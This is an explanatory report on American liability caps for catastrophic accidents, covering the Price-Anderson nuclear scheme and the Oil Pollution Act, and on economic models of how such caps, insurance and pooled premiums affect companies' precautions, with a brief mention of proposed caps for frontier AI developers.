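# Statutory liability caps for catastrophic accidents and their effect on precaution

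## Liability caps and how the nuclear and oil spill laws work

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total a liable party must pay for one accident. Victims, taxpayers or other companies bear any loss above the limit. Legislatures tend to enact caps for industries with a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. Two American examples are the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for nuclear reactors, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, for oil spills from ships, wells and other facilities.

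People have argued over the nuclear cap for almost seventy years. Critics say it passes the cost of accidents to the public and gives companies less reason to be careful. Defenders reply that private companies would never have built reactors without it. People have recently begun to have the same argument about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some proposed laws would cap their liability or shield them from it.

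### Why liability affects precaution

Precaution is anything a company does to make an accident less likely or less severe, such as installing a backup valve, building a thicker wall, or delaying work for a week to repeat a test. The company pays for all of it, but much of the benefit goes to neighbors who would otherwise have suffered the accident. Liability is supposed to make the company take the neighbors' losses into account. If it must pay for the harm it causes, it saves money by preventing that harm.

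A liability cap can remove a company's financial reason to take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose that a plant has a 3 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage to its neighbors, and that a safety system costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. The system prevents $2 million of damage a year on average, so it is worth having, and a company that would have to pay the full $1 billion has good reason to buy it. Now suppose that the law caps the company's liability at $100 million. The system then saves the company only $200,000 a year on average and still costs $1 million, so a company that looks only at its own costs will leave it out.

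The same arithmetic applies, without any cap, to a company that owns only $100 million and carries no insurance. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets and insurance. Bankruptcy then limits what the company pays, roughly as a cap would. A statutory cap therefore changes little if it is higher than anything the company could pay anyway, but it may change a lot if it is far below the wealth of a large oil company.

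Courts can hold a company liable under either of two rules. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it must pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Someone therefore has to decide what reasonable care was, and a company that took it owes nothing, even for a disaster. A cap can apply to either rule.

In return for a premium, an insurer promises to pay a company's damages up to some amount. This helps the company survive a bad accident and gives victims someone solvent to collect from. But the company may take less care because the insurer will bear part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers respond by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more, or leaving part of each loss with the customer.

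An indemnity is a promise to pay damages that another party owes. In the history of nuclear power the promise came from the federal government. It works much like insurance for the company that receives it, with the difference that a government need not charge a premium that matches the risk, and need not inspect anything as a condition of the promise. (In the nuclear case the government did inspect, but as a regulator.)

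### The subsidy claim and the necessity claim

Two claims recur throughout the debate over liability caps. The subsidy claim is that a cap passes accident costs to the public and so weakens precaution or encourages too much of the activity. The necessity claim is that no private company would have carried on the activity without a cap.

A liability cap can be both necessary and a subsidy, though advocates often treat the two claims as incompatible. Suppose that investors in 1957 would have refused to build a single reactor while they faced unlimited liability. The cap was then necessary, and it was a subsidy because it won them over by shifting a possible cost from them to somebody else. The remaining question would be whether the country got something worth that cost. A cap can also be a subsidy without being necessary, since Congress could cap the liability of an industry that would have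 gone ahead anyway.

A liability cap can subsidize a company by shifting accident costs to the public without making the company less careful, for instance if a regulator dictates the precautions or if the company would lose its own expensive plant in an accident. Evidence that the public carries part of the risk therefore does not establish that reactors or wells became more dangerous.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), defenders of the nuclear law also value it because it provides an assured source of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or not as quickly. This argument supports compulsory insurance more than a cap, because Congress could require a company to carry billions of dollars of insurance and still hold it liable for any damage above that amount.

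### The Price-Anderson Act from 1957 to 1982

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and operate nuclear reactors, but insurers were unwilling to write policies large enough for the worst accidents. Reactors are hard to insure because one loss could be enormous, nobody can predict it with confidence, and there are few reactors over which to spread it, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, prepared this report for Congress. It says Congress intended the Act to make money available for the victims of a catastrophic accident and to remove the deterrent that "potentially enormous liability claims" posed to private companies. Some companies testified in 1957 that they would stay out of the industry unless that deterrent was removed.

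Originally, the owner of a reactor had to carry $60 million of private insurance, the most then available, and the government promised to indemnify the owner for the next $500 million. The law capped liability at the total of $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. The government backed roughly nine-tenths of that amount.

Owners paid the government a small fee for the indemnity. The U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare* sets the rate at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. At that rate, a reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover. A private insurer charging the same amount could expect to break even only if a full loss occurred no more than once in about 5,500 years of operation. In 1957, nobody had enough operating data to judge whether that was a reasonable estimate.

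Congress then spent twenty years moving the burden off the Treasury. In 1965 it provided that the government's share would fall by a dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. The larger change came with the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975), whose stated purpose was the "phaseout of governmental indemnity". It replaced the government's money with retrospective premiums, which every reactor owner must pay after an accident at any covered reactor, once the site's own insurance has run out. Owners pay nothing beforehand. In 1975 Congress capped what an owner could owe at $5 million per reactor per accident.

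Each new reactor therefore added $5 million to the pool and reduced the government's indemnity by the same amount. When the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982, the pool reached $400 million. Together with $160 million in private insurance, that equaled the $560 million cap, so federal indemnity for large reactors ended, apart from some narrow cases.

The cap stayed at $560 million from 1957 to 1982. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that, in 2019 dollars, it was worth $5 billion in 1957 and about $1.48 billion in 1982. Inflation had cut the real value of what victims could collect by about 70 percent, while the industry had grown from almost nothing to eighty large reactors.

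### The nuclear cap today

In 1988 Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. This also raised the liability cap, which since 1982 had been the sum of the insurance and the premiums. Congress limited an owner's required payments to $10 million per reactor per year and added a surcharge of up to 5 percent for accidents that exhaust the pool. In 2005 it raised the maximum premium to $95.8 million and the yearly limit to $15 million, and required both to be adjusted regularly for inflation.

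Congress most recently extended the government's authority to bring new reactors into the system in 2024, by forty years to December 31, 2065. The draft that Hanson approved had recommended ten years. If Congress ever let the authority lapse, only later reactors would be excluded, because a reactor that enters the system stays in it for as long as it operates.

Today the money for an accident at a large reactor comes from two places:

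- Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. The figure rose from $450 million on January 1, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so that payments for one accident reduce what is left for another.
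- Beyond that, every owner owes up to about $158.0 million for each of its reactors, or $165.9 million with the surcharge. There are 95 reactors in the scheme, one of which (San Onofre 1, in California) no longer operates.

The total, about $16.3 billion, is the cap. Unusually, nobody chose this number. It rises if insurers offer more cover or utilities build more reactors, and it falls when owners close plants, which then leave the pool.

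Owners paid an average of about $1.5 million per site for the insurance in 2025, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They pay nothing for the retrospective layer until an accident happens, and no accident has yet been large enough to draw on it. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania remains the largest American case, and its $71 million in claims and legal costs stayed well within the site's insurance.

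Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity are still covered by the 1957 design. Liability is capped at $560 million, the owner buys a modest insurance policy, and the federal government indemnifies the owner for the rest. That indemnity ended for large reactors in 1982. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a planned plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each. One policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, and the government would pay the remainder up to the $560 million cap.

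### Who gets protection, and what victims must prove

The cap covers more than the company that runs the reactor, and the insurance and premiums pay for the liability of anyone who might be legally responsible for the accident. After Three Mile Island, this included the owners, operator, designers, engineers, maintenance firms and equipment makers. A victim can bring a claim to the reactor's licensee without working out which party was to blame.

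This is convenient for victims, but it also means that the maker of a faulty valve has little to fear from the public's claims, because others will pay them. The argument about precaution usually concerns utilities, but suppliers are, if anything, better protected, because they owe no retrospective premiums.

In return for the cap, Congress made it easier to sue over serious accidents. A 1966 amendment allows the federal regulator, now the NRC, to declare a large release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The defendants then lose most of their usual legal defenses. A claimant must show an injury or property damage, the amount of the loss, and that the released radiation caused it, but does not have to show fault. Congress did this because many states at the time had no strict liability for nuclear accidents, so claimants there would have had to prove negligence by experts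 in a field that few outsiders understood. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. In 1988 Congress removed a further limit of twenty years from the accident, which could have barred claims for cancers that take decades to appear.

Victims still have difficulty proving what caused their harm. A person with leukemia who lived near a damaged reactor cannot trace the disease to a particular dose of radiation the way a person with a flooded house can trace the damage to a burst dam. If a victim cannot prove the cause, the owner does not pay, whatever the cap.

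### What happens above the cap

If the damage exceeds the cap, the statute provides that Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". After a court determines that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage and proposals for paying for it.

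The wording is generous, but it creates no fund, and Arceneaux and colleagues note that it is neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee. The statute does not specify whose money Congress would use, so Congress could appropriate tax revenue or impose a special levy on reactor owners. With a levy, owners would pay more than the cap suggests. If Congress did nothing, the victims would bear the loss themselves.

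Critics are broadly right that the public bears the risk above the cap, though which part of the public would bear it is undecided. Owners also cannot be certain that they would pay no more than the statutory figure, because a future Congress might impose a levy on them. It is hard to know how much weight owners give that possibility when they decide on precautions, but it is probably not much.

### A $1 billion accident and a $100 billion accident

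If an accident at a single large reactor does $1 billion of damage to the public, American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $500 million, split equally among the reactors at about $5.3 million each. The owner of the damaged reactor pays no more per reactor than the other owners, and a company with ten reactors pays about $53 million wherever the accident happened. Taxpayers pay nothing, and every victim with a valid claim receives full compensation.

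Damage of $100 billion, taken as a hypothetical, would exceed the estimates that reactor owners have submitted to the NRC when renewing their licenses. Those estimates put the costs outside the plant from the most extreme accident at $6 billion to $57 billion. But $100 billion is plausible, because the Congressional Research Service puts the damages to the Japanese public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where three reactors released radiation, above $90 billion.

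The insurers again pay $500 million. Reactor owners now owe the maximum of $165.9 million per reactor, about $15.8 billion in total. That leaves some $83.7 billion, or 84 percent of the damage, that nobody has a legal duty to pay. The owner of the damaged reactor contributes $165.9 million, about one-sixth of 1 percent of the damage. The law limits retrospective premiums to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so paying the standard premium takes more than six years. To keep victims from waiting, the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners repay with interest.

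(If an American accident resembled Fukushima in involving three reactors at one site, the Congressional Research Service reckons that the limit would be $47.8 billion, since the retrospective premiums would apply once for each reactor. More than half of the $100 billion would still lie above it.)

Even well below the $16.3 billion cap, a reactor owner pays little of each additional dollar of damage. The insurer pays the first $500 million. From there up to the cap, an owner with one reactor pays about one cent of each further dollar, because the bill is split among 95 reactors. For that owner, a $15 billion accident costs roughly $147 million more in damages to the public than a $1 billion accident, spread over several years. If liability to the public were the only thing that made reactor owners careful, it would be a weak incentive well below the cap, and raising the cap would strengthen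 it only slightly. Abolishing the cap and making the owner of the damaged reactor pay the excess would strengthen it more.

An owner would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site. Price-Anderson does not limit these losses, which are separate from liability to the public.

### The Oil Pollution Act

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. It replaced an earlier law that had much lower liability limits. The party responsible for a spill is strictly liable, which means it is liable even if it took care. Its only defenses are an act of God, an act of war, or the fault of a third party. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010) explains that a contractor does not count as a third party, so an oil company cannot avoid liability by blaming the firm it hired to drill the well.

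The responsible party owes both removal costs and damages, and the distinction affects how the cap applies. Removal costs cover containing and cleaning up the oil. Damages are the other losses: ruined property, lost profits and wages, harm to wildlife and fisheries, lost tax revenue, the cost of extra public services, and the loss of fish or game that people depend on for food. If oil on a beach keeps guests away from a hotel, the hotel can claim its lost profits as damages, while the cost of the crew cleaning the beach is a removal cost.

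Liability for a spill from an offshore facility, such as an oil well, is unlimited for removal costs but capped for damages, at $75 million in 2010. The limits for ships depend on tonnage. For facilities on land, the general limit is $350 million for removal costs and damages combined.

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, and sank two days later. Oil escaped from the well for months, and the damage far exceeded $75 million.

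The law treats a mobile drilling rig like this one first as a tank ship, with a ship's limit, and then as an offshore facility for any costs above that limit. Lawyers had to work through both steps, although the result for damages is much the same.

A company loses the liability limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct, or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title, such a breach matters only if it was a proximate cause of the spill, so a missing signature on an inspection form would not normally be enough. The conduct of the company's employees and contractors counts as its own. The company also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill, refuses reasonable cooperation with the cleanup, or disobeys certain government orders without good cause.

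Price-Anderson has no comparable provision. A reactor owner that breaks the NRC's rules may face penalties, but it keeps its cap. The oil limit somewhat resembles a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Here, the company and its contractors must, roughly, obey the safety rules and avoid gross negligence. This should preserve much of the incentive to take the precautions that the rules require. It does less to encourage precautions that no rule requires, since a company that omits them may still keep the limit unless a court finds the omission grossly negligent.

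States may impose additional liability under their own laws, so a company may be liable for losses above the federal limit.

### The trust fund and the present limit

Congress made the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund responsible for much of the claims above the liability limit. This federal fund also pays for emergency cleanup and for other damages that the responsible party has not paid. A claimant normally goes to the company first. If the company denies the claim or has not settled it within 90 days, the claimant can go to the fund or to court.

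Most of the fund's money came from a tax on domestic crude oil and imported petroleum, recently 9 cents a barrel. The balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The tax expired on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS. While it lasted, the oil industry (or its customers, if companies passed the tax on) paid in advance for spill costs above the liability limit, which made the law fairer to taxpayers. The tax did nothing to encourage precaution, because careful and reckless companies paid the same rate.

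If a spill in 2010 had caused $500 million of removal costs and $500 million of other damages, a company that kept its limit would have owed $575 million, and claimants would have looked to the fund for the remaining $425 million. A company that lost its limit would have owed the whole $1 billion. If the spill had been a hundred times as large, with $50 billion of each, the company with the limit would have owed $50.075 billion. That would have left almost $50 billion of damages, about five times as much as the trust fund held in 2024.

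On this assumed division of the costs, the oil company pays half, even though its limit on damages looks tiny beside $16.3 billion. The reactor owner in the $100 billion accident paid only a sixth of 1 percent. Comparing the headline figures of the two laws is therefore misleading, because the oil law leaves a large and unlimited cleanup cost with the company that caused the spill, while the nuclear law spreads a much larger capped sum over the whole industry. The oil limit reduces the company's share most when a spill is cheap to clean up relative to the harm it does, for instance to fishing and tourism.

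By 2010, the $75 million limit had not changed in twenty years. The statute called for inflation adjustments at least every three years, but the federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) made the first one for offshore facilities only in January 2015, when it raised the limit to $133.65 million because prices had risen by 78 percent since 1990 (BOEM, 2014). A 2018 rule raised the limit to about $137.7 million, and in April 2023 BOEM raised it to $167,806,900, which it said was the most it could do without new legislation (*Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability*, BOEM, 2023). BOEM's *Published Rules* list no later adjustment as of July 2026, although another three years had passed by then.

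The main terms of the two laws, with current amounts, are these:

| | Price-Anderson Act, large reactors | Oil Pollution Act, offshore facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for one accident | About $16.3 billion for all liable parties together | $167.8 million for damages ($75 million in 2010); no limit on removal costs |
| Who pays below the limit | Site insurance up to $500 million, then all reactor owners, up to $165.9 million per reactor | The responsible party |
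| Need to prove fault | None after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" | None |
| Conduct that removes the limit | None | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, breach of federal safety rules, failure to report or cooperate |
| Losses above the limit | Congress decides who pays | Trust fund, as far as its money goes; state law may add liability |

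## What economic models predict about precaution under a cap

Economists analyze liability limits with a model of someone who can spend money to make an accident less likely. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) sets out this model for people who might cause more harm than they can pay for. A statutory cap can take the place of the injurer's assets in the equations, since both limit what the injurer pays.

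A company spends x on care each year. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The accident does harm h to other people. Counting everybody's costs, the best level of care is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)·h

A company that is strictly liable up to a cap K pays whichever is smaller, the harm or the cap. It therefore minimizes

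x + p(x)·min(h, K)

If the cap is at least as large as the harm, the company still pays for all the harm it causes, so the cap changes nothing. If the cap is smaller, the company spends too little on care, and the lower the cap, the less it spends. Under full liability, it would keep spending until the last dollar of care prevented one dollar of expected harm. With a cap set at a tenth of the harm, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm.

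### A worked example

Real precautions are often all-or-nothing, so a cap may or may not change a particular decision. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, so it is worth having. But if the company's liability is capped below $10 billion, the precaution saves the company an average of only 0.5% of the cap each year. The company therefore buys it only if the cap exceeds $4 billion.

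The company would therefore still take this precaution under a $5 billion cap, although victims could collect only half of their losses. The cap would subsidize the company by reducing its expected damages by $25 million a year, without making it less careful. Lowering the cap to $3 billion would make the company drop the precaution, and lowering it further to $1 billion would have no additional effect on this decision. Cheaper precautions remain worthwhile to the company under lower caps. If halving the chance of an accident cost only $2 million a year, the company would do it under any cap above $400 million.

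Other precautions, such as building a plant far from a city, reduce the damage from an accident but not its probability. Suppose such a measure would cut the harm from $10 billion to $6 billion. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent a year, that reduction is worth $40 million a year. Under any cap of $6 billion or less, the company gains nothing from the measure, however cheap it is, because it pays the full cap after an accident either way.

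The table treats each measure on its own and assumes a company rich enough to pay.

| Liability cap | Yearly saving to the company from halving the chance | Does it spend $20 million to do so? | Yearly saving to the company from cutting the harm to $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | No | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $15 million | No | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $25 million | Yes | Nothing |
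| $8 billion | $40 million | Yes | $20 million |
| No cap | $50 million | Yes | $40 million |

A low cap thus especially discourages measures that would make a catastrophe smaller. The Oil Pollution Act partly avoids this problem, because a company with unlimited liability for cleanup costs still saves money by spilling less oil.

### Whether the company operates at all

Now suppose the company would earn $30 million a year before any accident costs. Under a $1 billion cap, it skips the precaution, expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, and keeps $20 million. Under full liability, its best option is to buy the precaution for $20 million and expect to pay $50 million in damages. It would lose $40 million a year, so it stays out of the business, which makes the necessity claim true of this company.

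The public may still be better off without the plant. Without the precaution, the plant earns $30 million a year and causes $100 million a year in expected harm, so it is worth having only if it brings other people more than $70 million a year in benefits they do not pay for, such as cleaner air. If a regulator requires the precaution, the plant costs $20 million a year more to run, but expected harm falls to $50 million, so the benefits to others need to exceed only $40 million. Under the $1 billion cap, the company would still run the plant with the precaution, though it would keep just $5 million a year.

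No cap alone would lead this company both to operate and to take the precaution, because it operates only if the cap is below $3 billion and takes the precaution only if the cap is above $4 billion. A more profitable company might do both. For example, a company earning $60 million a year under a $5 billion cap would have $15 million left after paying for the precaution and expected damages.

The government could instead keep full liability and pay the first company a little over $40 million a year to operate. The company would then take every worthwhile precaution, and the cost would appear in the budget. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that the government cannot make such payments, and their conclusions depend a good deal on that assumption. In their model, companies bring benefits to others, and courts sometimes penalize companies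 that did nothing wrong. A regulator that identifies safe companies in advance can attract useful businesses that the fear of lawsuits would have kept out.

But the regulator also mistakenly clears some unsafe companies. Schwartzstein and Shleifer therefore find that a complete safe harbor is best only if even companies that skip needed precautions do more good than harm. In the worked example, that would require benefits to others of more than $70 million a year. If the benefits are smaller, the best policy in their model reduces the damages a compliant company must pay but does not eliminate them.

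The result depends heavily on what counts as a benefit to others. Schwartzstein and Shleifer include energy independence and jobs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, had already rejected this reasoning for deepwater drilling. They argue that all domestic oil production contributes to national security, so the riskiest kind deserves no special credit, and that almost any business creates jobs. Their objection seems right where a safer alternative would provide the same benefit, but weaker where nothing else could.

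### Companies that could not pay anyway

In the worked example, a company worth $3 billion skips the precaution even without a cap. Bankruptcy limits its loss to $3 billion, so the precaution would save it $15 million a year but cost $20 million. A cap of $3 billion or more therefore has no effect on this company.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that judgment-proof companies make two kinds of mistake. For example, suppose an electric utility with $100 million of assets is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, because it can lose only its $100 million, and may then spend too little on safety.

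Abolishing a cap can therefore cause companies with little to lose to replace rich ones, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out for oil drilling. With no cap, the plant that earns $30 million a year is a bad investment for a company worth $20 billion. But a company worth $2 billion expects to lose only $20 million a year in accidents, so it can operate the plant at a profit without the precaution. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would abolish the oil cap but allow deepwater drilling only by companies that could pay for a very large spill. They suggest a threshold of $20 billion, the size of the fund BP created after Deepwater Horizon.

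A rich company can also put a dangerous plant in a subsidiary that owns little else. One remedy Shavell discusses is to make the parent company liable too. This works best when the parent can control what the subsidiary does.

### Strict liability and negligence

The $4 billion threshold assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose that courts regard the $20 million precaution as reasonable care. Taking it then reduces a company's expected liability from 1% of the cap each year to nothing, so the company takes it under any cap above $2 billion. The company worth $3 billion, which skipped the precaution under strict liability, now takes it.

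Shavell proved that, under strict liability, the care judgment-proof injurers take rises gradually with their assets. Under negligence, they begin to take the right amount of care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might do.

Negligence does less than strict liability to discourage activities that are not worth their risks, because a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Even with no cap, the company earning $30 million a year would operate, spending $20 million on the precaution and keeping $10 million. Its neighbors would bear $50 million a year of expected harm. A careful company therefore needs a cap much less under negligence than under strict liability, unless it fears that a court will wrongly find it careless.

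Courts must also be able to judge what reasonable care was. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer strict liability for deepwater drilling because outsiders have difficulty identifying the right precautions. Under strict liability, only the oil company needs to identify them.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care takes money, a judgment-proof company takes more care under strict liability than under negligence, which reverses Shavell's ranking. Part of the reason is that a company facing bankruptcy pays for care with money its victims might otherwise have collected. Shavell notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. It also disappears if a company is much richer than its statutory cap, because spending on care then doesn't reduce what victims can collect. Shavell's ranking therefore probably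 holds for rare accidents and rich companies.

A legislature can combine a cap with a test of care by withdrawing the cap from companies that fail the test, as the Oil Pollution Act does. Suppose a company loses its $1 billion cap if it omits the precaution. Omitting the precaution then costs $100 million a year in expected damages, while taking it costs $25 million a year, including the remaining expected damages. The company that earns $30 million a year now operates and takes the precaution. Losing the cap is a sufficient deterrent only if the company is worth more than $2.5 billion. The condition gives companies no added reason to take precautions that the test doesn't cover.

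### Liability and regulation

A regulator could order the precaution instead. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how the harm varies across companies and must set one standard for all of them. Suppose an accident at a second, remote plant would do $2 billion of harm, and the $20 million precaution would prevent only $10 million of harm a year there. Under full liability, the plant near the city would take the precaution and the remote one would not, which is the right outcome. A uniform rule would be wrong for one of them. A $1 billion cap also removes the difference in what the owners would pay, because each would owe $1 billion after an accident, and neither takes the precaution.

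Regulation does better than liability when companies could not pay the damages, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the cap would have to exceed $8 billion before the company in the example bought the precaution. This matters for radiation injuries, whose cause is hard to prove.

Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is often best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if liability is weak enough, as it can be under a very low cap, no company does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing to safety. Safety then depends on whether the regulator knows enough to write good rules.

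Regulation also lets companies ignore the harm that remains after they comply, so too many may operate. In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. He concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment usually need substantial direct regulation.

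### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure fully. If it is worth $3 billion and could do $10 billion of harm, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses it could escape through bankruptcy. The law can require it to buy insurance anyway.

Suppose the company must carry $10 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected damages. If the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution, it charges $50 million a year with the precaution and $100 million without, so the company takes the precaution. The premium also forces the company to consider whether the business is worth its risks.

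If the insurer cannot see whether a company takes a precaution, the premium is the same whether or not the company takes it. A fully insured company then has no financial reason to take care, and it may be less careful than when its own assets were at stake. Shavell expected this problem to be worse for behavior than for equipment. An insurer can easily check that a safety device exists, but it may struggle to find out how well a utility trains its reactor operators.

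The law could instead require companies to own a minimum amount of assets. This avoids moral hazard, but it excludes some companies that should operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents might cost millions of dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Its owner might be willing to pay $100,000 to operate but not have millions in assets. Shavell shows that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care. If they cannot, either may be better. Kim and Koh find, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, that it may be best to ban judgment-proof people from an activity completely when people can reduce the size of the harm but not its probability.

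Compulsory insurance that stops at the cap does not restore the incentives the cap removes. With a $1 billion cap, the precaution lowers even a perfectly calculated premium by only $5 million a year. Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore propose a yearly tax equal to the expected damage above what a company can pay. In their illustration, an oil well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a spill costing more than $20 billion, with an average cost of $50 billion for such spills. The operator can pay the first $20 billion, so its tax is a thousandth of the remaining $30 billion, or $30 million a year.

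In the worked example, such a tax on the uncovered $9 billion would be $90 million a year without the precaution and $45 million with it. The precaution would therefore save the company $45 million in tax and $5 million in damages, which together equal its full value of $50 million. A flat tax, like the old one on each barrel of oil, would not provide this tax saving. But setting the tax requires estimates of both the small chance of a catastrophe and how much a precaution reduces it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that there is little evidence on either, which is a serious problem for their proposal.

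### Equal shares and risk-rated shares

Price-Anderson's retrospective premiums are a kind of compulsory mutual insurance with equal shares. Suppose 100 companies each own one identical plant and equally share the full $10 billion of harm from an accident at any of them, with no cap. Each company then pays $100 million after an accident. One company's $20 million precaution saves that company $500,000 a year and the other 99 a combined $49.5 million. If all of them took it, each would save $50 million a year, but none will take it when each decides separately. Victims receive everything they are owed, but each company has no more reason to be careful than it would under a $100 million cap.

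Richardson (2011), in *We Can Do Better on an Oil Spill Liability Cap Compromise*, made this objection to a compromise that two senators proposed after Deepwater Horizon. The compromise would have raised the oil spill liability cap to $250 million and created a pool, funded by all drilling companies, to pay damages above it. If a company caused a huge spill, its competitors would have paid most of the damages above the cap. Richardson also feared that victims would stop suing under state law, which had no cap outside Louisiana, because collecting from the pool would be easier.

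*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) calculates how long a nuclear utility would delay the safety improvements required after Three Mile Island if it wanted to maximize the value of its investment. The NRC required utilities to install computer displays of important safety information, write better emergency procedures and set up emergency response centers, but it set no common deadline. A utility that waited would pay less, because the equipment was becoming cheaper as other utilities adopted it, but would run a higher risk of an accident in the meantime.

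They assumed the improvements would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. The first utilities would pay $17 million, and $8.5 million of that would fall by 10% a year. State regulators would let a utility recover 90% of the investment through electricity prices, but its customers would not pay for retrospective premiums. An accident would also cost the utility about $100 million a year for replacement power.

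The simulation varied the maximum retrospective premium, then $5 million per reactor, and the discount for a utility that had installed the improvements. The results are in years of waiting:

| Maximum premium per reactor | No discount | 10% discount | 20% discount | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| $25 million | 3.73 | 3.45 | 3.18 | 2.92 |
| $45 million | 3.65 | 3.16 | 2.70 | 2.26 |
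| $65 million | 3.58 | 2.88 | 2.24 | 1.65 |
| $85 million | 3.50 | 2.61 | 1.81 | 1.08 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 2.35 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

If every utility pays the same premium, raising it from $5 million to $65 million brings installation forward by only about twelve weeks. If safer plants get a 30% discount, the same increase brings installation forward by about two years. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million the following year and kept equal shares, so on these figures the increase should have had little effect on precaution.

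A rough calculation from the same assumptions explains the difference. The improvements reduce a plant's own chance of an accident by 0.003 percentage points a year, so with equal premiums of $65 million they save the utility about $2,000 a year in expected premiums. A 30% discount saves it $19.5 million after an accident anywhere in the industry. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident is about 3% a year, so the discount is worth about $585,000 a year on average.

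Most of this incentive comes from the discount on bills for other plants' accidents. The discount will improve safety only if whoever sets it can tell which plants are safer. Dubin and Rothwell suggested basing it on the ratings insurers already used to adjust premiums for each site's own policy. To keep the pool from shrinking, owners of riskier plants would have to pay more.

The simulation's exact waiting times deserve little weight because, as Dubin and Rothwell say, they depend on the assumed costs, interest rate and accident risk. The retrospective premiums would also matter less if state regulators let utilities charge customers for them. The contrast between equal and risk-rated premiums is more dependable, because it follows from who pays for whose accidents.

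### How well the assumptions hold

These models assume that companies respond to small changes in small probabilities. Dubin and Rothwell cite Peter Huber and Donnamarie McCarthy's objection that engineers and financial analysts cannot make such fine calculations about safety, and reply that utility executives behave rationally even if they cannot explain their reasons. In related work, Dubin and Rothwell found that plants with more equipment failures and operating errors had installed the new safety displays sooner. This fits their view that operators of riskier plants have more reason to act quickly, but it does not test whether the liability cap mattered.

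Viscusi and Zeckhauser are more doubtful. Psychological research suggests that people overestimate small risks but undervalue reductions in them, and the two economists see little evidence that companies do much better. A 10% chance may count only 1.2 times as much as a 5% chance to someone making a decision. If the same ratio held between 1% and 0.5%, the company in the worked example would value the precaution at about $17 million a year under full liability, and would not buy it. Such a company might be too frightened to enter the industry without a cap, but once in it, might take little extra precaution if the cap were removed. That would strengthen the claim that the industry needs a cap and weaken the argument that caps reduce precaution.

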